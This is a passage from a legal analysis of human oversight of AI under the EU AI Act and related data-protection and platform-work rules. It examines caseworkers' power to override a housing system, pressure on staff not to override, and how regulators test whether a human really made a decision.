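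### Which duties carry fines

Article 99 sets the penalties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces it as amended. Article 99 lists Article 16, which obliges providers to comply with Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14, but does not list those four by number.

| Duty | Who has it | Maximum fine set by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, logging, instructions and design for oversight | Provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
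| Cooperation with a deployer that has become the provider | Original provider | €15 million or 3% |
| Following instructions, assigning overseers, controlling input data, monitoring, keeping logs and informing people | Deployer | €15 million or 3% |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | None; left to national law |
| AI literacy | Provider and deployer | None; left to national law |
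| Giving authorities correct and complete information on request | Both | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a large company, the limit is the higher figure, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for a badly designed system. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower figure, so a software company in this category with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. Since the amendments, the lower limit also applies to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

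The housing office may not face a fine, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine its public bodies. The same failure to train caseworkers could lead to a fine in one country and only a warning in another. Where fines are possible, the authority has to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the organisation had taken. An office could therefore defend itself with good evidence of how its caseworkers work.

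The provider and the deployer may also have different supervisors. If the software company developed the general-purpose AI model inside its housing system, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the housing office. The AI Office can fine companies under its supervision for breaches that Article 99 does not list, including breaches of the literacy duty. The two authorities must cooperate, but neither directly oversees both the screen that the company designed and the caseworker who uses it.

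### How each side depends on the other

The company has to design for caseworkers it may never meet. Article 9(5) requires it to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect them to have, and the "presumable context" of use. It might reasonably assume that a trained caseworker spends twenty minutes on each file. If the office allows only three, an oversight measure that worked in the company's tests may fail in practice. The company can do little about that, and Article 9(3) limits its responsibility to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The company may learn of the problem through monitoring after the sale, but only if offices report it.

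The office has the opposite difficulty. It has to follow instructions that it did not write and base its monitoring on them. If the company never mentions that the system handles recent job losses badly, the office can follow every instruction and still refuse the warehouse worker. The company also has an incentive to write cautiously. An instruction to "review the complete file before every decision" is easy for the company to write and shifts much of the blame to an office that doesn't have time to follow it. Article 13 offers some protection by requiring instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but an office would need considerable technical knowledge to discover that something was missing.

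Article 26(2) requires the office to provide competent and properly supported overseers whatever the company's instructions say, so the office cannot rely entirely on the company. Each side could still blame the other for a missed error. The company could show that the screen displayed the dismissal letter, and the office could show that the caseworker had completed the recommended course.

Settling such a dispute depends on what it means to oversee a system "effectively". The Act's more than sixty definitions cover neither that word nor human oversight. Article 14(1) requires that people *can* oversee the system effectively, which might mean only that they have the necessary information and controls. Under Article 14(2), however, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise harm, and a design that almost never leads people to catch an error would be hard to call effective on that basis.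 Suppose caseworkers in a test notice three of the eight wrong recommendations in a hundred files. The Act does not settle whether the design has passed. Article 9 requires the company to set thresholds before testing, but it does not require one for errors that people catch or specify how high it should be.

### What the 2026 amendments left open

When legislators reopened the Act, they could have addressed this, but they only changed the dates and softened the literacy duty, leaving the text of Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 and 26 as it was. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only gave itself more time. She objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little of human oversight could make the same complaint about the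 delay, because companies will face the same undefined word in December 2027 that they would have faced in August 2026.

The amendments require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, including those on oversight, for AI in regulated products. It can do so only where existing product law gives equal or better protection. This could affect AI in medical devices, but not the housing system, which is high-risk because of how it is used.

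When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it justified the delay by arguing that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed difficulties with implementation, and that introducing the rules gradually allowed it to learn from those already in force. The recitals also cite the missing standards and authorities, and the risk that costs would rise significantly under the old date. They maintain that the changes do not reduce the level of protection.

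The argument about cost is persuasive. A small software company that redesigned its screens in 2026 might have had to redesign them again once standards appeared, and an office with a complaint might have found no authority ready to receive it. The claim about protection is harder to accept for the sixteen months of delay, when applicants cannot rely on the oversight duties. After that, protection depends largely on the guidance and technical standards discussed in "Proof from records, checklists and standards". Monitoring a system after sale is the main way for a provider to learn how caseworkers use it, and the Commission's guidance on such monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

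## The overseer's power not to use the system

A caseworker who knows that the housing system reads income records but not letters must also be able to act on that knowledge. Under Article 14(4)(d), in the European Commission's online text, she must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. A person's presence is therefore not enough, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on legal penalties and human oversight, states that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override.

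### Four acts

The Act defines none of the four acts, and they overlap. The clearest way to separate them is by when the caseworker steps in.

- **Not using the system.** A woman who has just left a violent husband applies for housing, and every income record is in his name. The caseworker decides the application by hand and never runs the system.
- **Disregarding an output.** The system recommends approving a man whose employer has changed its payslip format. The caseworker no longer trusts the income figure, so she ignores the recommendation and works from his bank statements. She may still approve him.
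- **Overriding an output.** The system recommends refusing the warehouse worker. The caseworker finds the dismissal letter on page four and enters an approval instead.
- **Reversing an output.** The refusal has already gone out when the caseworker finds the letter. She withdraws it and restores the applicant's place in the queue.

A provider that builds only a button for changing the recommendation lets the overseer override it, but may not have provided for her other options, such as not using the system or disregarding its output. Disregarding is also hard to detect. If a caseworker ignores the recommendation and reaches the same result, the log records an acceptance and her override rate does not change.

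The more natural reading of "or" is that the overseer chooses among the four acts, since the sentence describes what she must be able to decide. A provider might still claim that offering just one of them is enough.

### Who holds the power

Article 14(4) gives these abilities to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". The housing office could cancel its contract with the software company, but that would not help a caseworker with one doubtful file. If only the director may approve a departure from a recommendation, the director is the real overseer and would have to know the files.

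The company must design the system so that the caseworker can exercise her power not to use it. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legislators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this. Article 26(2) requires the office to give overseers the necessary authority, but neither article expressly requires it to let a caseworker press the override button.

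An office that wanted a manager's signature on every override could cite its freedom to organise its own resources under Article 26(3). But the European Commission's text grants that freedom "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which hardly covers a rule that cancels such a measure. A caseworker who needs permission to override arguably lacks the necessary authority. Reviewing her overrides afterwards is easier to defend, because her decision has already taken effect.

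### A power or a duty

Point (d) gives the caseworker an ability but does not require her to use it. The Act's oversight duties fall on providers and deployers, not on her personally.

A duty may still follow indirectly. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise harm. A caseworker who reads the dismissal letter, sees that the recommendation is wrong and lets the refusal go out defeats that aim. If this happened regularly, the office would struggle to show that it had put competent people in charge. Her obligation to decide correctly comes from other sources, such as her employment contract and national administrative law. The wording supports only a power, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as a warning sign if nobody ever used that power.

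The phrase "in any particular situation" lets the overseer set the system aside for one file while the office keeps using it for others. It also makes a closed list of permitted reasons hard to justify. For example, a policy that allowed overrides only for typing errors would not cover the dismissal letter. She does not have to prove a malfunction first, but the article doesn't stop the office from asking for her reasons.

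However, the measures are required only "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, conclude that not every high-risk system will need every measure on the list in full, and that this flexibility creates legal uncertainty. A provider might use the phrase to justify leaving out the override. This argument would be weak for a system that advises on one housing application at a time, because an override costs little to build and a wrong refusal can leave someone without a home. The argument is stronger where human intervention would probably make things worse.

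The Commission's 2021 proposal contained point (d) in almost the same words. It qualified the list with "as appropriate to the circumstances", and the final Act added proportionality, a criterion that Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, call decisive in the legislative process. More importantly, the proposal mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a non-binding recital, as Sterz and colleagues point out. Under the proposal, the company would have had to build an override, but no binding rule would have required the office to authorise anyone to use it.

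### Stopping, suspending and refusing to start

Three other rules in the Act end or prevent the use of a system, and an office could easily confuse them with point (d).

| Rule | Who acts | What it affects | When it applies | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(d) | Overseer | One case or output | In any particular situation | Power |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Overseer | The running system | When she needs to intervene or stop it | Power |
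| Article 26(5) | Deployer | All use of the system | When use according to the instructions may present a risk | Duty |
| Article 26(8) | Public-sector deployer | All use, before it starts | When the EU database does not list the system | Duty |

Article 14(4)(e) covers the stop button. Suppose a housing office's system processes applications overnight, and in the morning the caseworker finds that it is refusing everyone from one district. Overriding the refusals one by one would take days, so she halts the run. The procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", a condition that the 2021 proposal lacked. Here, a safe state would mean that unfinished applications stay open, because stopping the system would cause harm if it treated them as refused.

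Article 26(5) places the duty to suspend on the office. The duty applies when the office has reason to consider that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights within the meaning of the Act. The office must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. One mistaken refusal would rarely be reason enough, but the office could not easily ignore it if caseworkers overrode thirty refusals in a month because the system had missed a recent job loss. It would learn of the pattern only if caseworkers had used their power to override and someone had counted the overrides. Like the American rule on discontinuing non-compliant uses, this duty stops the whole use and does not help with a single file.

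Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds that the system it intends to use is missing from the EU database must not use it, and must inform the provider or distributor. Nobody has discretion to use the system anyway, however confident a caseworker is in it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The caseworker needs more than the button to really use her power. Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible for what happens, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

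*Causal power* means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Points (d) and (e) mainly serve this condition. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the overseer's actions are ignored by default. The housing software would offer a pseudo-option if it accepted the caseworker's approval and then restored the original refusal during its nightly update. An override that takes twelve clicks is unattractive but still a real option, so it satisfies this condition even if few people will use it.

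She also needs *epistemic access*, meaning she must know enough about her situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. Article 14(4) supports this by requiring that she can understand the system's limits and interpret its output. Sterz and colleagues notice that the list in Article 14(4) leaves out the system's *input*. This matters in the warehouse worker's case because the output is easy to understand and the mistake is in the input, last year's income. A caseworker who understood the recommendation perfectly could still miss the error if the screen did not show which records the system had used.

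*Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. A person can lose it through exhaustion, or because the work is too dull for anyone to keep paying attention. The Act deals with this only indirectly, through awareness of automation bias and the "necessary support" that the office must provide.

The law is weakest on *fitting intentions*. The overseer must want to reduce risks, with suitable regard for other people's interests, but Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in the Act because it regulates what people do. Their example is a manager who must make recruitment fairer and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These roles conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A caseworker who must both check recommendations and clear a backlog has a similar problem. *Design Considerations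 for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivation depends on how an employer designs the overseer's job. A badly designed job can also lead some people to override correct outputs to feel needed.

Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a commentary on Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who uses three markers instead: the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The two lists largely agree, though Fink's does not include intentions separately. Neither sets a threshold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so an office can use their conditions to find a missing element but not to certify that oversight works.

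### Where the power is hard to use

Suppose the housing software will not open the decision screen until the system has produced a recommendation, and the office has disbanded the team that calculated income by hand. The caseworker can still disregard or override the recommendation, but she can't decide without the system. Even overriding is difficult if the approval form requires an income figure that only the system can calculate. The Act does not expressly require a manual procedure, but a provider that takes point (d) seriously would let the software accept a decision without a recommendation, and the office's duty of support could include keeping someone who can calculate income by hand. The office can test its arrangements by checking whether it can decide an application when the system is down.

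In recruitment, the system may exclude people before the overseer sees them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a pipeline in which software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores how well each CV matches the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision. If 300 people apply and 20 reach the shortlist, she can reject any of the 20 but has no occasion to reinstate any of the other 280. Their exclusion is also an output of the system, so point (d) should cover it. To reverse an exclusion, she would need to see the full ranking and be able to move applicants up. Regularly checking a sample of the excluded files would show her where to look.

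Choosing in advance which outputs the overseer reviews can sometimes be useful. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could set aside the files of applicants whom the system had obviously evaluated fairly, leaving the overseer more time for the others. But she would have to be able to reopen those files.

Some AI systems act too fast for anyone to review their decisions first. One that protects an electricity network, for example, might disconnect a faulty line within milliseconds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer need not take part in every decision, but must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so. In the control room, this would mean setting limits beforehand, reconnecting the line, and stopping the system if it goes wrong. The overseer can then mainly reverse the system's actions or stop it, which doesn't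 help when the harm is permanent, as it could be if the power cut switches off a patient's ventilator at home and the line is reconnected an hour later. Protection against such harm has to come from the limits and from testing. Griesel and Matschak report that the expert group whose work preceded the Act considered human oversight one safeguard among several, so that intensive testing might make up for weaker supervision.

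It can be unclear what counts as an output when an AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps. If the housing office replaced its system with an agent, the agent might take 300 steps on each application, including retrieving tax records, writing to the applicant's former employer, calculating income, drafting a decision and updating the waiting list. A caseworker who had to approve every step would soon approve them without reading them. If she saw only the final recommendation, it would be too late to stop the agent from telling the former employer about the application.

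*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that such systems may need continuous monitoring, intervention during actions and review afterwards. To keep intervention practical, the software would hold an action that requires human authority and continue with steps that don't depend on it. Once the overseer decides, the software would check the dependent steps against current data before carrying them out. The letter to the employer, for example, would wait for the caseworker while the agent went on reading tax records. This gives her a real choice while keeping the delay manageable. But someone has to decide beforehand which actions to hold, and a mistake in an action that isn't held can still distort the recommendation.

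### Staff held to a prediction

An employer can allow staff to override a system and still make them afraid to do so. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, documented such pressure at NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurance group UnitedHealth. NaviHealth managed nursing home care for patients in privately run Medicare plans, which cover older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compared each patient with six million others in a database and predicted a discharge date. Case managers collected the medical records, ran the algorithm and could recommend a longer stay. The company's physician reviewers made the final decision on payment.

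Internal documents show that in 2022 NaviHealth expected case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days predicted. For 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1 per cent. The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays were expected to total less than 101 days. One sick patient could need far more extra days than this margin allowed. In a case that an association of nursing homes reported to the Senate, the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days for a patient who needed intravenous medicine for about 16 days more. Unless other patients left early, those extra days alone would use up the 1 per cent margin on 1,600 predicted days, which is about 120 patients with similar predictions. By comparison, one case manager had 27 patients at a time, and 40 in one recent week.

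Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly departed from the prediction needed retraining. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said NaviHealth fired her for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including the one for keeping to the prediction. Staff who pressed for longer stays often failed to get them. In 2021, employees complained that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Several former employees thought the algorithm was useful but objected to how the company applied it.

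UnitedHealth said it neither used the tool to deny care nor rewarded employees for doing so. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and NaviHealth said the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence on discipline comes mainly from a few former employees, some of them anonymous. Even if the company described its procedure correctly, a case manager who requested a longer stay made her own figures worse.

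There is much weaker support for the widely repeated claim that the algorithm had a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to a lawsuit filed in November 2023, which alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were later overturned. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those patients may have had unusually strong cases, so the figure does not measure how often the algorithm was wrong. By September 2026 the suit had survived a major challenge, and the company had been forced to turn over internal information. Medicare's regulator told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but cannot end care based on that prediction alone.

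NaviHealth's case managers had a formal way to disagree, but the target discouraged them from using it. A provider can do little in its software about a customer's performance targets, so under the AI Act overseers would have to rely on the deployer's duty to give them authority and support. If the housing office capped overrides at 1 per cent while 8 per cent of its system's recommendations were wrong, its caseworkers would have to let at least seven errors stand in every hundred files.

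*AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026), an opinion piece, describes companies that dismissed senior staff and now hire them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. A contractor who can lose the next assignment has even less reason to object than an employee. The AI Act does not expressly protect either from dismissal for overriding a system, though other EU law does protect people who oversee systems on work platforms (see "How other laws test whether a human made the decision").

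### Blame for rejecting advice

Fear of blame can discourage overrides even where no target exists. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a dilemma for social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin calls the person in this position a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for the system's failure.

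Htin's main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The case shows how blame can fall on an overseer, but this driver had failed to step in rather than rejected advice. Htin gives no figures on how often courts or employers penalise professionals for overriding a system, so the argument about the social workers' trap is plausible, but Htin doesn't show how large the risk is.

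American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading all the attachments at the housing office costs €10 in staff time, 8 in 100 recommended refusals are wrong, and a wrong refusal costs the applicant €3,000. The expected loss is 0.08 × €3,000 = €240, more than the €10 cost of reading the attachments, so failing to read them would be negligent. Under the formula, a caseworker who reads the file and approves the warehouse worker based on a letter that later turns out to be forged also fares well, because she took the sensible precaution.

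Htin warns that, in practice, courts may reason backwards from the harm and assume that someone must have been careless. A record of the AI's advice makes this worse for a person who rejected that advice. A caseworker who rejects a good recommendation has made a mistake that is theirs alone and can be seen in the log, whereas the mistake of accepting a bad one is shared with the system. The formula also gives little guidance when the system detects something that people cannot. If a program finds a tumour from patterns too subtle for human sight, a doctor has no realistic way to check it, and the burden of doing so "approaches infinity". Htin would therefore place more of the legal duty on the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

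*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the AI Act does not directly regulate liability, although its division of duties will affect who has to answer for mistakes. Sterz and colleagues' conditions suggest a moral limit on the overseer's responsibility. If the office gave the caseworker too little time to find the letter, she lacked epistemic access, and on their account she was not responsible for missing it.

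### The case against free discretion

Giving overseers more freedom also has drawbacks. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Point (d) gives this person the same power as a conscientious colleague. Ordinary inconsistency between overseers is probably more common than such abuse. For example, two warehouse workers might lose their jobs on the same day, and one's caseworker accepts a dismissal letter while the other's insists on a new tax statement. The system would at least have treated them alike. Organisations often buy such systems because human decisions are flawed, and then ask the same humans to correct the system. The evidence on whether their corrections help is mixed (see "Whether people reject wrong advice in practice").

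Corrêa and colleagues defend human oversight on three grounds: people can correct biased outputs, answer for decisions, and respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. They describe a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability or cares for siblings at home, and offers extra time or support. A rigid standard would have penalised the student for the same results. They accept that overseers may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but still regard oversight as a worthwhile extra safeguard.

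Consistency is also worth less when the system is consistently wrong, as it would be in refusing both warehouse workers. But a provider can find and fix one repeated error more easily than many unrelated ones, so this reply works best if the office reports its overrides to the provider. Fink's defence is more modest. According to Leiden University's summary, she argues that people are not very good at checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected a hearing. A caseworker who phones the warehouse worker may learn about the dismissal even if the letter never reached the file.

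Overrides can be biased or arbitrary, which is a good reason to review them but not to cap their number. A cap would stop the admissions officer's racist overrides only after he had reached it, and it would also stop the caseworker's justified overrides beyond that number. An office could instead have a second person read a sample of decisions and compare overrides across groups of applicants. Written reasons would help too, but if caseworkers have to write them only when they disagree with the system, agreeing becomes easier. Asking for a sentence of explanation on every refusal, whether or not the system recommended it, would remove that incentive. The Act does not prescribe such checks, and Corrêa and colleagues criticise its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight.

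## How other laws test whether a human made the decision

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, so no court or regulator has had to decide whether a caseworker's power not to use a system was real. For years, data protection authorities have dealt with the related question of whether a person made a decision or merely passed on a computer's output. If a person really took part, the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. An organisation therefore benefits from claiming that its staff decide, much as an American agency benefits from arguing that an output is not the principal basis for a decision.

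### Article 22 and token involvement

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces limits on fully automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone. The current European version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

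Refusing a social benefit has legal effects, so whether Article 22 applies to the housing office depends on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading, which would let the office avoid the rule with one click by a caseworker. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight has to be more than "a token gesture", according to the passages quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

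Under the Dutch draft, this depends on whether the reviewer has more information than the algorithm, or can get it, and whether she can disregard, complete or correct the data. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot make such judgements, the decision may still count as solely automated. Our housing caseworker would pass if she could open the fourth page of the attachments, take the dismissal letter into account and approve the application, but not if the form accepted only the system's income figure.

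Pressure on reviewers also matters. The draft describes an insurance claims intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often, which resembles NaviHealth's target for case managers. A reviewer may also distrust her own impression of a job applicant when the algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership, because a number is easier to defend than an impression. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, and its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says that time pressure and unclear systems can affect the decision.

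Polish job centres show how a formal power to override a system can fail this test. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and organisational pressure often kept them from doing so, according to *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor.

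Public bodies may not have checked for such problems. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch authority advised the finance ministry that software may select tax returns and benefit claims for scrutiny if meaningful human intervention follows. Ten months later, in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it was still urging the tax administration to make a plan for checking whether its selection tools comply with Article 22.

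### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) looked instead at how much the computer's output determined the result. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the personal data it held about her and to erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

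The court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. The case must involve a decision, automated processing alone must have produced that decision, and its effects on the person must be legal or similarly significant. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically. On the effects, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating that score is already an automated decision, even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

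Otherwise, the court reasoned, OQ might not get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA could withhold one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a calculation it did not know. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A lender that regularly granted loans despite low scores, after weighing other evidence, could argue that the score did not play the "determining role" the court described.

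This test is hard to apply to an accurate system. If the housing system is right 92 times in 100, a caseworker who judges every file correctly will still agree with it 92 times. Her agreement rate is close to that of a colleague who follows the system without reading the files, and the court did not say how often staff must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The judgment also leaves open whether its reasoning covers a recommendation that stays within one organisation. The gap that worried the court is smaller in that case, because the housing office runs the system and is responsible for the refusal. Still, an office whose caseworkers confirm almost every recommended refusal would be unwise to rely on that difference.

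### Enforcement since SCHUFA

A later ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, makes it easier for people to find out how a decision was made. The Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The organisation can no longer refuse to answer by citing trade secrecy, and must put any such claim before the authority or court. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. The warehouse worker could use this right to learn that the system relied on last year's income, if the decision to refuse her counted as an automated decision.

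In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed the largest penalty so far, fining Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator, which cooperated in the case, gives the ground as the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

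Uber has appealed. It told Sterling of Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the regulator's account of the facts holds, the fine shows that having no reviewer fails the test, but not how much review is enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to answering that in April 2023, in an earlier case about drivers Uber had accused of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed those accounts, but the court found that it had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. The company had to produce evidence of the review beyond its own description of the procedure.

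Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new wording, under which an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal was part of the same reform package as the AI Act amendments. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part in May 2026, while the data protection part proceeded separately. The original Article 22 was still in force when Rijo described the law in October 2026. The proposed wording would widen the circumstances in which an organisation may make decisions without a person, but it would leave open what counts as a person's involvement.

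### The British test

Section 80 of the United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* puts the regulators' idea into law by defining a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule took effect on 5 February 2026. The section also relaxed the restrictions on solely automated decisions. British organisations may now make significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards, but tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

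The British data protection regulator explains the test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

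The reviewer should do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. The regulator gives housing support as an example of a public service where approval or refusal has a legal effect, so the rules would cover a British version of our housing office.

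*Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's findings on recruitment, gives the most useful worked example. Software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Those rejections count as solely automated, even though he clicked on each one. In a second example, a recruiter reads every applicant's score, answers and CV before deciding, which counts as meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers the ICO examined believed that their software only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice it made them.

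A single recruitment round can therefore include both human and automated decisions. The successful applicant gets a human decision and the rejected one gets an automated decision, even though the same manager handles both. A description of the procedure would not show this difference.

The regulator is more lenient in another example. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager issues a warning "following a review of that data". The regulator accepts this as meaningful involvement without saying whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. A manager who only rechecked the clocking-in times might not pass under the Dutch draft, in which the reviewer notices the dentist's appointment.

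The British guidance is still a draft and will inform a statutory code of practice. When the ICO published *AdTech 3.0* (2026) on 13 November, it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Public bodies that pass the test may still have to provide human review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, notes that other law requires it for many decisions outside these rules.

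### The Californian definition

California puts its test in the definition of the technology it regulates. Its privacy agency's rules cover technology that processes personal information to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it, which means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. The duties begin on 1 January 2027 and apply to businesses, so they would cover a large private landlord that screens tenants but not a public housing office.

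Human involvement has three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. She must review and analyse the output together with other relevant information, which the law firm Ogletree calls an active review. She must also have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If all three requirements are met, the business does not have to provide the notices, opt-outs and explanations that the rules otherwise require. A landlord's employee who understands the tenant score and may overrule it, but looks at nothing else, does not meet the second requirement.

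Earlier drafts would have covered much more. According to the National Law Review, the agency proposed in 2023 to include any system that helped people decide "in whole or in part", and a later draft still included systems whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. A landlord whose careful employee gave the score great weight would have owed applicants the notices under that later draft, but does not under the final rules. Applicants' rights now depend on how the employee works, which they cannot observe.

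### Protection for the person who overrides

Unlike these rules, the EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, protects the reviewer. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Article 10 requires them to have enough staff to oversee how individual automated decisions affect the people who work through the platform. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override an automated decision. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act gives overseers a comparable power, but the directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this job.

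An employer could still give a different reason for dismissing an overseer, such as late paperwork, and the dispute would then be over the real reason. But a target like NaviHealth's would be much harder to defend on a work platform, at least if managers disciplined staff who missed it by overriding the system.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker must receive written reasons, can ask for a review, and must get a reply within two weeks. These rules address the Uber drivers' complaint fairly directly, but the article does not specify how carefully the human must consider each case. An employee who confirmed suspensions one after another might satisfy its wording, and the driver would then have to rely on the GDPR's rule against token involvement.

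Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state missed the deadline, an overseer there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, so her protection depends on whether and how her country has legislated.

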